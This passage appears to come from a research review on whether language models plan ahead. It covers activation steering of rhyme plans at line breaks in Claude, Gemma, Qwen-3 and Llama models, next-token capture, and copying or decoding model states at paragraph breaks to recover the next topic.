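The result is also weaker evidence than the Haiku experiment that models plan at the newline. Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a large effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it was still slightly less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information bypasses the newline, since later tokens can attend directly to the unsteered last word. They tested this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to the last word, the newline, or both. The model still planned well with one blocked, though the highest regeneration scores required both tokens, and it could no longer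 complete the rhyme well with both blocked. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, likewise found that only Gemma 3 27B, of the models they tested, causally relies on rhyme information at the line break.

Steering the models toward an exact word proved harder than steering them toward a rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried to make the models prefer "light" to "night", or the reverse, after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so the vector had to specify the word itself. Steering at the newline shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suspect that planning for particular words develops in larger models, which would fit the stronger result in Haiku. However, they had only a handful of usable prompts for building these vectors, so poor vectors may explain part of the weak effect.

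### Planned answers to questions

The same method works to some extent outside poetry. Maar and colleagues paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". For each of 20 pairs, they built a vector from 13 questions per noun, then used it to steer the model at one token near the end of a new question. If the vector changes the planned answer from "an elephant" to "a whale", the article should change too.

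It did in all 23 models, but the nouns themselves were harder to control than rhymes. When the question clearly pointed to the other noun, steering produced the target noun far less often than a question written for that noun would have. The researchers suggest that a clear question spreads information about its answer over several tokens and layers, so changing it in one place is not enough. Steering had more influence on the answers to neutral questions, such as which large mammal is endangered.

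In a harder version, Gemma 3 27B had to say how many keys are left when there were seven and four were lost, continuing an answer that began "Now there". When steered toward one key, the model wrote "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When given the word "is" without steering, it never wrote "1", so the verb alone does not explain the changed number.

Over the full set of test questions, though, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9 percent of cases. In the other direction, it changed "is" to "are" in 53 percent of cases but never changed the number from 1 to 3. Steering thus changed the words leading up to the answer without changing the answer itself, which is the reverse of forcing a noun without its article. If the vector had altered a single plan for both the verb and the number, they should have changed together.

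### Editing the plan as text

Both methods so far require someone to find the right feature or collect contrasting examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to change the planned rhyme by editing a description in English. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to turn an activation vector into a short text and another to turn the text back into a vector. The researchers train the two models together so that the reconstructed vector matches the original as closely as possible.

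They returned to the carrot couplet with a newer and larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the newline after "grab it", the description spoke of a comic verse likely to end in "rabbit". They edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and converted both versions back into vectors. Subtracting the original from the edited one gave a difference Δ, which they added at the newline alone:

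h' = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In one example, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the overall success rate at roughly 50 percent. Even at strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80 percent of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because some became partly incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the newline's activation with the vector made from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the difficulty with Opus,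 but Opus's plan may also extend over several tokens.

Edited descriptions are easy to read but often contain false details. The one for the carrot couplet includes a stray line about someone painting in a white jacket. The edit replaced the carrots as well as the rhyme, so it changed more than the planned ending. Training also takes a lot of computing power. The main stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The researchers wanted to show that the descriptions' contents are causally connected to what the model writes, not to outperform other steering methods. The altered rhymes support that connection.

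### Why a rhyme is easier to control than tone or honesty

In some models, a change at the end of one line can determine the sound or word that ends the next line, and the model adjusts the words in between. This is good evidence that intervening on a plan can work over a distance of about ten tokens. None of these experiments compared boundary steering with token-level steering at equal success rates, so they don't yet show that boundary steering is more reliable.

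A rhyme also has a fixed place at the end of the line, so a researcher can check whether the planned word appeared there and whether the preceding words made it more likely. A gloomy tone is harder to locate because it may show in the choice of events, in the adjectives or in what the writer leaves out. Changing a rhyme has to work only once, but a tone has to last, and a vector that makes one sentence gloomy may have no influence on the next paragraph.

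Honesty raises a further difficulty because it depends on how a statement relates to what the model represents as true. The target word "green" is the same in every poem, but the honest answer is "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, so a vector that favored either word would make some answers honest and others dishonest. An intervention to promote honesty would have to change how the model uses its knowledge to choose an answer, and the rhyme experiments offer little guidance on where to make that change. In Gemma 2 9B, even the attention heads that carry a rhyme contribute little when the model answers a question with a noun.

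A model can also reach the target word without doing what the user asked. When Haiku ended its line in "green", it met the researchers' criterion for success but did not write a rhyming couplet.

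## Tests of the rhyme result in smaller open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to plan a rhyme at the newline. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether open models do the same, by checking whether changing the activations there also changed the rhyme. The models had 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and in nearly all of them the newline had little or no influence on the rhyme. The experiments also showed how steering at a boundary can seem to work while changing only the next word.

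### Choosing "a" or "an" in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen first tested planning only two tokens ahead. They gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the model continued with the right article. Every model chose "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, but the two smallest models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters (0.6B and 1.7B), did so by always choosing "a", the more common article. The 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the 14B model chose it in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it.

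When given the correct article, the small models usually wrote the expected noun, so finding the noun was not their difficulty. In a similar test with numbers, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they had computed the answer but had not used it to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had gotten right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had gotten wrong, whereas multiplying random features did not help.

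The researchers checked whether these features promote "an" directly by repeating the intervention while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the influence passed through other features, including some that promote the article. This is good evidence of backward planning, but only over a distance of one word.

### Fetching a rhyme near the end of the line

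Over a whole line of verse, the same models planned much less. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the 14B model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. Given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Features for the sound of "stayed" are active at the end of the first line, but the model makes little use of them as it begins the second. About halfway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active. Attention heads then retrieve the sound from the end of the first line, and the model writes "laid".

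The researchers tested this account by strengthening the end-of-line signal when the model had written only three tokens of the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". In the same models, suppressing the signal cut the rhyme rate to below 20 percent on couplets they had previously rhymed.

Next, at the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The 14B model then ended its line in the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, a substantial effect for a model that produces an ordinary rhyme only 60 percent of the time. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than it would have from random sampling alone.

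However, the new words didn't clearly lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then had the model complete each line while they still steered it toward the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme for either line. They conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward in couplets but shows no strong backward planning.

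Hanna and Ameisen's result seems to conflict with that of Maar and colleagues, who used a regeneration test and found backward planning in every model they tried, including several from the Qwen-3 family. The results may differ because the tests did. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and stopped steering, so only the words of the second line could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering, either of which could hide a small contribution from the second line's wording. Their test measures whether that wording adds much when the model already has a strong cue to the rhyme, which is a harder standard to meet.

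They did find hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such features to steer how models continued simple children's stories, the 14B model sometimes added a suitable lead-in, such as "a recurring dream" for "dream". But only about 10 percent of its outputs contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit the word.

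### Rhyme information that most models don't use

Ma and Rui asked where models store information about the rhyme and whether they use it at that location. They tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's last word from the activations at a single token.

In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the rhyme word clearly better than a probe at the first word of the second line. The later token can draw on the same text, so a probe there should do about as well if the newline held only what the model had read so far. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead, about the distance from the newline to the rhyme, did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the models seem to gather information about the rhyme at the newline.

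Ma and Rui tested whether the models use it by running each one on pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the activations at one token with those from the other first line, then counted how often the model's second line rhymed with that other line's last word. The table gives the results for six of the models with the activations replaced at every layer.

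| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to interventions at the newline. In the other models, the newline contained information about the rhyme that the model used little or not at all. Inserting activations from an unrelated sentence, or a vector of zeros, at the last word almost never produced the other rhyme, so disturbing the model there was not enough.

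Ma and Rui also replaced activations in Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time. In the early layers, changing the last word's activations alters the rhyme, but changing the newline's does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect of the last word drops sharply and that of the newline rises, peaking at 63 percent at layer 33.

This appears to happen because attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline. If a researcher changes the last word before the heads copy the rhyme, they copy the new one. Changing the last word later doesn't affect the copy at the newline. If the researcher instead changes the newline before layer 28, the last word keeps the original rhyme, and the heads still copy it to the newline.

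Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carry from the last word to the newline produced the other rhyme 57 percent of the time, which was about 90 percent of the peak effect. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

The patching results rest on only five pairs of first lines, and at layer 33 the success rate varied from 40 to 90 percent between pairs. A separate steering experiment with ten rhyme families had similar results. Steering Gemma 3 27B at the newline, somewhere in layers 30 to 40, produced the target rhyme 85 to 95 percent of the time. Steering Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B at the newline had almost no effect, although both models are larger.

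Hanna and Ameisen also found that a model's output in prose was easier to predict from its activations than to control. A probe at the last token of a prompt could often predict which animal the model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

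### A strong effect on the wrong word

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Haiku experiment on four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. The first prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature for "around" at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of that word from about 5 in 100 million to 48 percent. Injecting it at any newline had no effect.

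Jacopin had described this pattern in an earlier paper as a replication of the Haiku result, but corrected the claim in July 2026. The effective token was a whole line before the rhyme in Haiku, but right next to the rhyme in the small models.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline after the third line and had the models write the whole fourth line. At that newline, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme, injected a feature for a word with a different rhyme, or did both. Including unsteered lines for comparison, the experiment produced 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and transcoder.

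The intervention strongly affected the next word. In one Gemma 2 2B setup, 703 of 720 lines began with "around" under the combined intervention, compared with none of the 720 unsteered lines. In Llama 3.2 1B, 470 of 540 lines began with the injected word "that", compared with one without steering. But the rhyme did not change. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", the last word of the third line.

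This is next-token capture, in which the intervention determines the token that follows it and the model then continues normally. The whole line may differ from the unsteered one even though no plan for its ending has changed, because a line that starts with "Around" has to continue differently from one that starts with "Her heart".

In the same Gemma setup, 38 of the 720 steered lines ended in "around" or a word that rhymes with it, compared with 21 of the unsteered lines. In the steered lines that ended in "around" itself, the model may only have repeated the injected word. Excluding all lines that ended in "around" leaves 23 steered and 17 unsteered lines, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

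Jacopin also tried stricter counts that exclude any line containing "around". No steered lines with the new rhyme remain in these counts, and Jacopin concludes that steering removed rhymes the model would have produced by itself. The stricter counts can't support this conclusion because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around", so at most 17 could have qualified. The comparison of 23 with 17 is fairer, and it shows no clear effect in either direction.

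In the other three setups, the new rhyme appeared in at most four steered lines. The lowest success rate the experiment could have detected ranged from 1.3 to 6.1 percent across setups, far below the 70 percent that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Haiku.

### Random features and borrowed activations

A change at the last token of a prompt has the most direct influence on the next word, so a steering effect confined to that token doesn't show that the model makes its decision there. Jacopin tested this by injecting random features at every token of the prompts that stopped just before the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, each of the ten random features also had its main effect at the last token, where it raised the probability of the word it normally promotes.

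No random feature or direction, however, raised the probability of the intended rhyme word above 0.007 percent, compared with 48 percent for the feature chosen to promote it. The control does not account for the Haiku result, because the effective token there was several words before the rhyme and had no such direct influence on it.

These interventions all relied on features chosen because they promote particular words. A model might store its plan in a form that such features miss, so Jacopin ran a further test without a transcoder. It used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced all the newline's activations in one poem with those from the other, then had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

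The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could have detected a success rate of about 1.4 percent. The model kept to the original rhyme about as often as before.

The newline's activations did differ between the two poems, so they contained some information about the third line's last word. The replacement made the model begin its line with the other poem's last word 33 times, compared with 4 at baseline. This is next-token capture again, though much weaker, and it occurred with activations the model itself had produced.

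The design limits what these results show in several ways. The tests used only four prompts for each Gemma setup, three for Llama and one for Qwen-3. The patching test used only Gemma 2 2B because Llama 3.2 1B seldom rhymed on poems of the required form. Gemma rhymed in fewer than a third of the lines, which left less room for a new rhyme to appear. The features that Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the token where the intervention worked, so suppressing them could not remove an existing plan and only added another push away from the original rhyme.

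### Is it a matter of scale?

One explanation for the negative results is that the models are too small. Within Qwen-3, larger models plan better for articles, and within Gemma 3 only the largest model uses the newline. Haiku is probably far larger than any model Jacopin tested.

But size can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B does not use the newline, although it has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 2 9B at the newline, whereas Ma and Rui found no effect in the larger Gemma 3 12B. Greater size may help within a family, but architecture or training must also matter.

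Hanna and Ameisen suggest one way training could affect how much a model plans. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token of existing text. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own text and is scored on the result, may encourage more planning. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally showed more signs of planning than base models. Jacopin tested only base models.

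### Plans elsewhere, or no plan at all

Another possibility is that small models plan in a form or place that the experiments missed. Jacopin's patching test makes it unlikely that the newline of Gemma 2 2B contains a usable plan in some unfamiliar form, but it provides little evidence about other tokens. The test left the third line's last word unchanged, so if the model gets its rhyme from that word, replacing the newline should have no effect. In Ma and Rui's experiments, replacing the last word changed the rhyme in most models, including 59 percent of the time in Llama 3.2 1B.

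Jacopin regards improvisation as the simplest explanation, meaning that the model chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's couplets fit this fairly well, because the model retrieves the rhyming sound so late. But pure improvisation is hard to reconcile with the regeneration test, in which the earlier words of a line helped predict its rhyme.

Most of these results fit an account between the two, in which the model keeps the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line, retrieves it a few words before the end of the second, and adjusts the final phrase to match. The wording would then hint at the rhyme, as in the regeneration test, even though the model had no plan when it began the line. Even in Gemma 2 9B, which does use the newline, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward mostly affect words near the end of the line. If this account is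 right, the best time to change a rhyme in many models is in the middle of a line, and steering at the line boundary would be too early.

### A changed plan or a changed memory

The same account gives a reason to doubt that steering at the last word, which worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, is evidence of planning. If someone edits the prompt so that the first line ends in "light" instead of "wing", the second line will rhyme with "light" even if the model never plans. A vector added at "wing" might do the same thing inside the model by changing the remembered sound. The model would then find a rhyme for that sound in the usual way.

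The literature review *Axes of Planning in LLMs* describes a distinction from earlier research between breadcrumbs and pre-caching. Breadcrumbs are information that helps a model with its current prediction and happens to be useful again later. In pre-caching, the model computes information that has no immediate use but is meant for a later prediction, and only this resembles planning. The sound of a word is a breadcrumb, since a model would probably represent it whether or not a rhyme was due.

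Maar and colleagues' best reply is the regeneration test, which showed that the wording of steered lines leads up to the new rhyme. They also checked that the vector wasn't just swapping one spelling for another. Most of the rhyming words are single tokens in the Gemma models, so "light" and "night" don't share a final token that the vector could have replaced.

This reply shows that the altered information affects the model's wording before the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the information was already a plan when the researchers altered it. The regeneration scores would look the same if the model remembered the new sound, formed a plan halfway through the line and adjusted the remaining words, which it could do.

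This doubt applies less to steering at the newline, because the newline has no sound of its own for the model to store. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when no further rhyme is needed. The model therefore seems to store the rhyme at the first newline for use in the next line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the newline, and steering there doesn't work in that model.

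Jacopin also points out that the steering vectors differ greatly in length between models, which complicates comparisons. Maar and colleagues multiplied every vector by 1.5, whatever its length. In the three models Jacopin checked, the original lengths were 4.0 for Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 for Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 for Gemma 2 2B. The vector added to Gemma was therefore about 29 times as long as the one added to the smaller Llama. If one model responds more strongly than another, the reason could be that its vector was longer.

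Ranking models by how well they respond to the same multiplier is unsafe when their steering vectors differ in length. The steering may still have been equally strong, because a model with larger activations needs a longer vector to change them by the same proportion. This matters less for judging whether steering works within a given model, since each steered line has an unsteered line from the same model for comparison.

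Jacopin also reports that the method made Llama 3.2 3B rhyme less often and Gemma 2 2B rhyme more often. In these tests, Jacopin added the vector about four fifths of the way through the layers. Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, which at the last word was usually an early one, so the choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement.

### How to detect next-token capture

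Next-token capture was easy to notice in Jacopin's poems because the same odd word opened almost every line. It would be harder to notice in a gloomy paragraph that opened with "Unfortunately", because that word suits the intended tone.

The simplest check is to compare the words that follow the steered token with the openings of unsteered text. If steering has changed the opening, the researcher can test the new opening without steering, as Maar and colleagues did with the verb "is" in their question about lost keys.

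The reverse test keeps the steering but forces the model to begin with the words it would have written without steering. If the intended change still appears later, a changed opening can't have caused it. This test may underestimate the effect of steering, because the original opening also makes the original continuation more likely, so the test is most convincing when the change still appears.

The measure of success should also require more than producing the injected word. In the rhyme experiments, this means not counting lines that end in that word. It is better to choose this rule before looking at the results, and to check that it leaves enough steered samples to compare. A random vector added at the same token is still a useful baseline. Jacopin also replaced the newline's activations with those from a poem whose third line ended in a different word with the same rhyme. This should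 not change the rhyme, and it had no clear effect.

The results should include the actual rates with and without steering. In one of Jacopin's Qwen-3 setups, an injection just before the rhyme made the target word almost 34,000 times as likely, but its probability was still only 0.9 percent.

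## Changing the topic at a paragraph break

Most open models in the rhyme experiments made little use of the newline, but they may use a paragraph break more, because a new topic can affect the first word of a paragraph, while a rhyme matters only several words into a line. Researchers have tested how much a model represents at the break about the next paragraph by copying its activations from the break into an otherwise empty text and letting it continue.

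### Copying the state at a blank line

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues introduced the method in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (2024), using Gemma 2 9B. In an example from their later work, the prompt asks for 50 words on cleaning a house, then 50 words on either monster trucks or polycystic kidney disease. The model writes the cleaning paragraph and a blank line, which is a single token. The researchers save the activations at that token in every layer. They then start a new run on a text containing only a start marker and a blank line, and replace the activations at this blank line with the saved ones.

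The model continues the new text, which contains neither the prompt nor the cleaning paragraph. If it writes about monster trucks more often than expected by chance, the saved activations must have supplied the topic.

In the 2024 experiment, Gemma wrote 1,000 two-topic texts from 20 prompts. A separate network turned each paragraph into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers measured the cosine distance between the original second paragraph and the new one. This distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and about 1 when the texts are unrelated. The average was 0.973 for paragraphs written from an unaltered blank line and 0.214 for those written from the copied activations.

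That comparison favors copying, because the activations in the last layer determine the next token. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore also gave the unaltered model the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph. One token reduced the distance to 0.616 and two reduced it to 0.303. Two tokens thus achieved

(0.973 − 0.303) / (0.973 − 0.214) = 0.670 / 0.759 ≈ 88 percent

of the improvement that came from copying. The researchers conclude that the first two tokens seem to contain most of the information in the copied state, but not all of it.

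### Decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried the method on more varied texts written by a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. They also used SONAR, a network that converts text to vectors and back. They trained a linear map to predict SONAR's vector for the next paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break, then used SONAR to convert the predicted vector into text.

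The table compares both methods with several baselines. Similarity is the cosine similarity to the original paragraph, so higher is better. For subject match, another language model judged whether the two paragraphs came from the same field or related ones, such as history and archaeology.

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity | Subject match |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line alone (chance) | 0.20 | 4% |
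| Copied activations | 0.43 | 43% |
| Trained linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 | not compared here |
| Full original context | 0.82 | 99% |

The trained map did slightly better on similarity than revealing five tokens, and copying did slightly worse. The map was especially good at recovering the subject, which even revealing ten tokens matched only 51 percent of the time. But only 3 percent of the map's paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15 percent for copying and 17 percent for revealing five tokens.

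The results were weaker for whole documents. The researchers trained a similar map on the newline after the prompt to predict an outline of the full response. The predicted outline matched the real one's subject at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24 percent. For an outline about student loans, the map predicted a list of school costs that repeated "Increased Expenditure" many times.

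Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't plan whole documents or stores such plans in a form that a linear map can't read. The repetition also suggests that SONAR had trouble turning the predicted vectors into outlines. Even the subject matches are weak evidence of planning, because the prompt already describes what the document should cover.

### When the next topic appears

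To see when information about the second topic appears, the researchers returned to Gemma 2 9B and copied activations from each token within ten positions of the break. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the original second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The high similarity after the break is expected because the model has begun to write about the second topic by then. The rise at the break is more informative because the model has not yet written any of the second paragraph.

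Human writers seem to prepare their next sentence while finishing the current one. If Gemma did the same with paragraphs, steering at the break might come too late. The low similarity before the break gives no sign of such early preparation, but a state copied from the middle of a sentence may lead the model to finish that sentence, which could hide information about the next topic.

The researchers also replaced individual tokens near the break with a blank line. When the blank line came five tokens early, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the usual place. A blank line may therefore prompt the model to retrieve the next topic from the instructions, even before the first paragraph is finished. The effect varied greatly from token to token and occurred only in some cases.

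To find which layers matter, the researchers combined the saved states from the monster truck and kidney disease runs, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. Switching the source of the first 25 of Gemma's 42 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Switching layers 25 to 35, roughly 60 to 80 percent of the way through the model, changed it by 0.15 to 0.25. The final layer added about 0.1, which the researchers attribute to its control over the first token.

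These layer results come from a single pair of topics. In a longer blog post about the work, *ParaScope*, Pochinkov explains that single outputs were noisy, so the comparison used the best match among 64. The comparison therefore measures what the model can produce from a combined state, not what it usually produces.

### Does readable information amount to a plan?

*ParaScopes* counts a model as planning a later stretch of text if a researcher can decode information about that text before the model writes it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on a model's activations for a prompt to predict six properties of its response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal chosen for a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on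 a claim would match the facts.

The probes predicted all six better than chance in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they still worked on other datasets for the same tasks. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan parts of their responses as soon as they have processed the prompt. But they say it is an open question whether these representations influence the response.

Some of the six properties are poor examples of plans. A probe that predicts that the model will answer wrongly may be detecting the difficulty of the question rather than a plan to answer wrongly. Similarly, a probe that predicts response length may be detecting the kind of request, since a request for a detailed explanation usually gets a longer response than a request for a date. A predictor that sees only the words of the prompt would be a fairer baseline than chance.

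Hanna and Ameisen object that information a probe can read from a model is not a plan unless it passes their causal tests for forward and backward planning. They based their story experiment on Dong and colleagues' animal test, and both teams got similar probe results for Llama 3 8B. But when Hanna and Ameisen swapped the activations at the last prompt token between two stories, the model rarely switched to the other story's animal. In more than 70 percent of the swaps, the animal did not change at all, even though the swap forced the model to begin with the other story's first token.

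The swap worked better in Llama 3 8B than in the Qwen-3 models. Other tokens in the prompt may also have influenced the choice of animal. The words before the animal gave little sign of backward planning. For example, one continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives could describe many other animals.

Hanna and Ameisen's objection applies fully to the trained map in *ParaScopes*, because the model never uses the map's output. It applies less to copying, where the model writes from the saved activations. Copying shows that these activations can cause a paragraph on the topic when nothing else is available, but not that the model relied on them to write the original paragraph, when it could still read the prompt.

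### Information left for later

Even if later tokens use the activations at a break, the model may not have computed them for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the distinction between pre-caching, in which the model computes activations for later tokens to use, and breadcrumbs, which only happen to help later.

They tested for pre-caching by changing how models learn. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to improve the predictions there and at every later token. If ℓ_j is the error at token j, and θ_i stands for the weights as used at token i, the training signal is the sum of

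∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i for all i ≤ j

Wu and colleagues removed the terms with i < j, so that errors at later tokens no longer affected how the model learned to process earlier ones. They call this myopic training. If a myopic model does nearly as well as an ordinary one, the task requires little pre-caching.

They first built a task in which pre-caching should help. At random positions, the model had to apply a function to each of the previous ten numbers and add the results. Elsewhere, it only had to repeat the current number. The best strategy was to compute the function for each number as it arrived, before the result was needed. In one version, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 from always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

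Myopic training only slightly hurt the performance of small models such as GPT-2 on ordinary text, which suggests that they rely mostly on breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, and the researchers describe it as non-negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

By this distinction, the topic at a paragraph break looks like a breadcrumb, since the model already needs it to choose the first word of the paragraph. A rhyme sound stored at a newline is better evidence of pre-caching because it is of little use for choosing the first word of the next line.

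Steering may work in either case, because changing a breadcrumb changes the later text if later tokens depend on it. But a breadcrumb only needs to contain what helps predict the next word. This would explain why the state at a break contains the general subject but few of the facts that appear later in the paragraph.

How far ahead the information extends also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed activations into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes before and after a given point had in common. They found information about later tokens when the task required looking ahead, as in finding a path, but the information was concentrated near the next token when only local grammar mattered. A short paragraph on an assigned subject may not need much preparation, and a proof or a story with a twist might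 need more.

### The topic or only the opening words

A copied state might determine only the first few words, which then determine the topic. This would be a paragraph-length case of next-token capture. Many of Gemma's paragraphs began by naming their subject, as in "Renewable energy sources are", so a correct opening could be enough to set the topic. The similarity scores may also exaggerate how well the rest of the paragraph matches, because the networks that compare texts can give extra weight to the first few tokens.

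Some examples in *ParaScopes* fit this explanation. One original paragraph began "Understanding your migraine triggers", but the paragraph generated from the copied state began "Understanding the importance of sleep" and never mentioned migraines. Another original began "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy", and the generated version replaced "meritocracy" with "nothingness". Both generated paragraphs kept the opening phrase but lost the topic. In the migraine example, however, the trained map produced a paragraph about migraines, so the topic was readable at the break even though the model did not use it when continuing from the copied state.

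Copied states also seem to contain more than an opening. According to the *ParaScope* post, the prompts for the 20 topic pairs included an instruction not to name either topic, so the first word was less likely to reveal the topic, though a word such as "temples" still could. In one of the 2024 examples, two copied runs opened with a disclaimer about professional advice that was not in the original, but they still went on to discuss the original topic, renewable energy.

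The strongest evidence comes from the combined states for monster trucks and kidney disease. The researchers set each layer's activations separately, so a change in layers 25 to 35 could not reach the final layer and directly alter the first token. It could affect the paragraph only when later tokens attended to the blank line. The middle layers still had a larger effect than the final layer, so at least in this example, much of the topic information did not depend on the first word.

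Copying often failed to transfer more specific topics. When the original paragraph was about recent findings in astrophysics, all three copied runs produced text about artificial intelligence instead. Pochinkov and colleagues report that, in dozens of informal trials with more complex topics, the blank line contained only part of the topic. A better test would force two copied runs with different topics to begin with the same neutral sentence. If the paragraphs then diverged toward their own topics, the opening words could not explain the difference.

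### From a copied state to a steering vector

These experiments suggest that a paragraph break is a reasonable place to try to change the topic, but they don't show that this works in ordinary text. If the prompt is a request for a paragraph on kidney disease and a researcher replaces the state at the break with one from the monster truck run, later tokens can still attend to the prompt, which competes with the copied state in a way that an empty context does not.

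The 2024 study gives some reason to expect a topic changed at a paragraph break to persist, because within a paragraph, Gemma's attention went almost entirely to earlier tokens in the same paragraph. But even a little attention to the prompt might be enough to recover the original topic, and in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, the animal usually stayed the same when the rest of the prompt remained in place.

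Copying also differs from steering in what it changes. If h is the activation already at the break and s is the saved one, copying sets

h' = s = h + (s − h)

in every layer. This is the same as adding the difference s − h, which has to be worked out again for each new text. Steering instead keeps the existing activation and adds the same vector in every text.

Copying a state therefore transfers the first word, the format and everything else in the saved activation along with the topic. The researcher also has to get the state from a run in which the model is about to write on the desired topic, usually because it was prompted to, and in that case prompting alone would be simpler.

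A researcher could make a reusable vector for monster trucks by averaging the model's activations at breaks before paragraphs about trucks, then subtracting the average at breaks before paragraphs on other subjects. If truck paragraphs tend to open with the same words, the vector would also promote those words. The layer results suggest adding the vector about 60 to 80 percent of the way through the model.

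Maar and colleagues built their rhyme vectors in much the same way and changed the rhyme with the original first line still in the context. This is a stricter test of control than copying into an empty text. But a rhyme vector has to influence only one line, while a topic vector would have to counteract the prompt for a whole paragraph.

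## Steering reasoning at the breaks between steps

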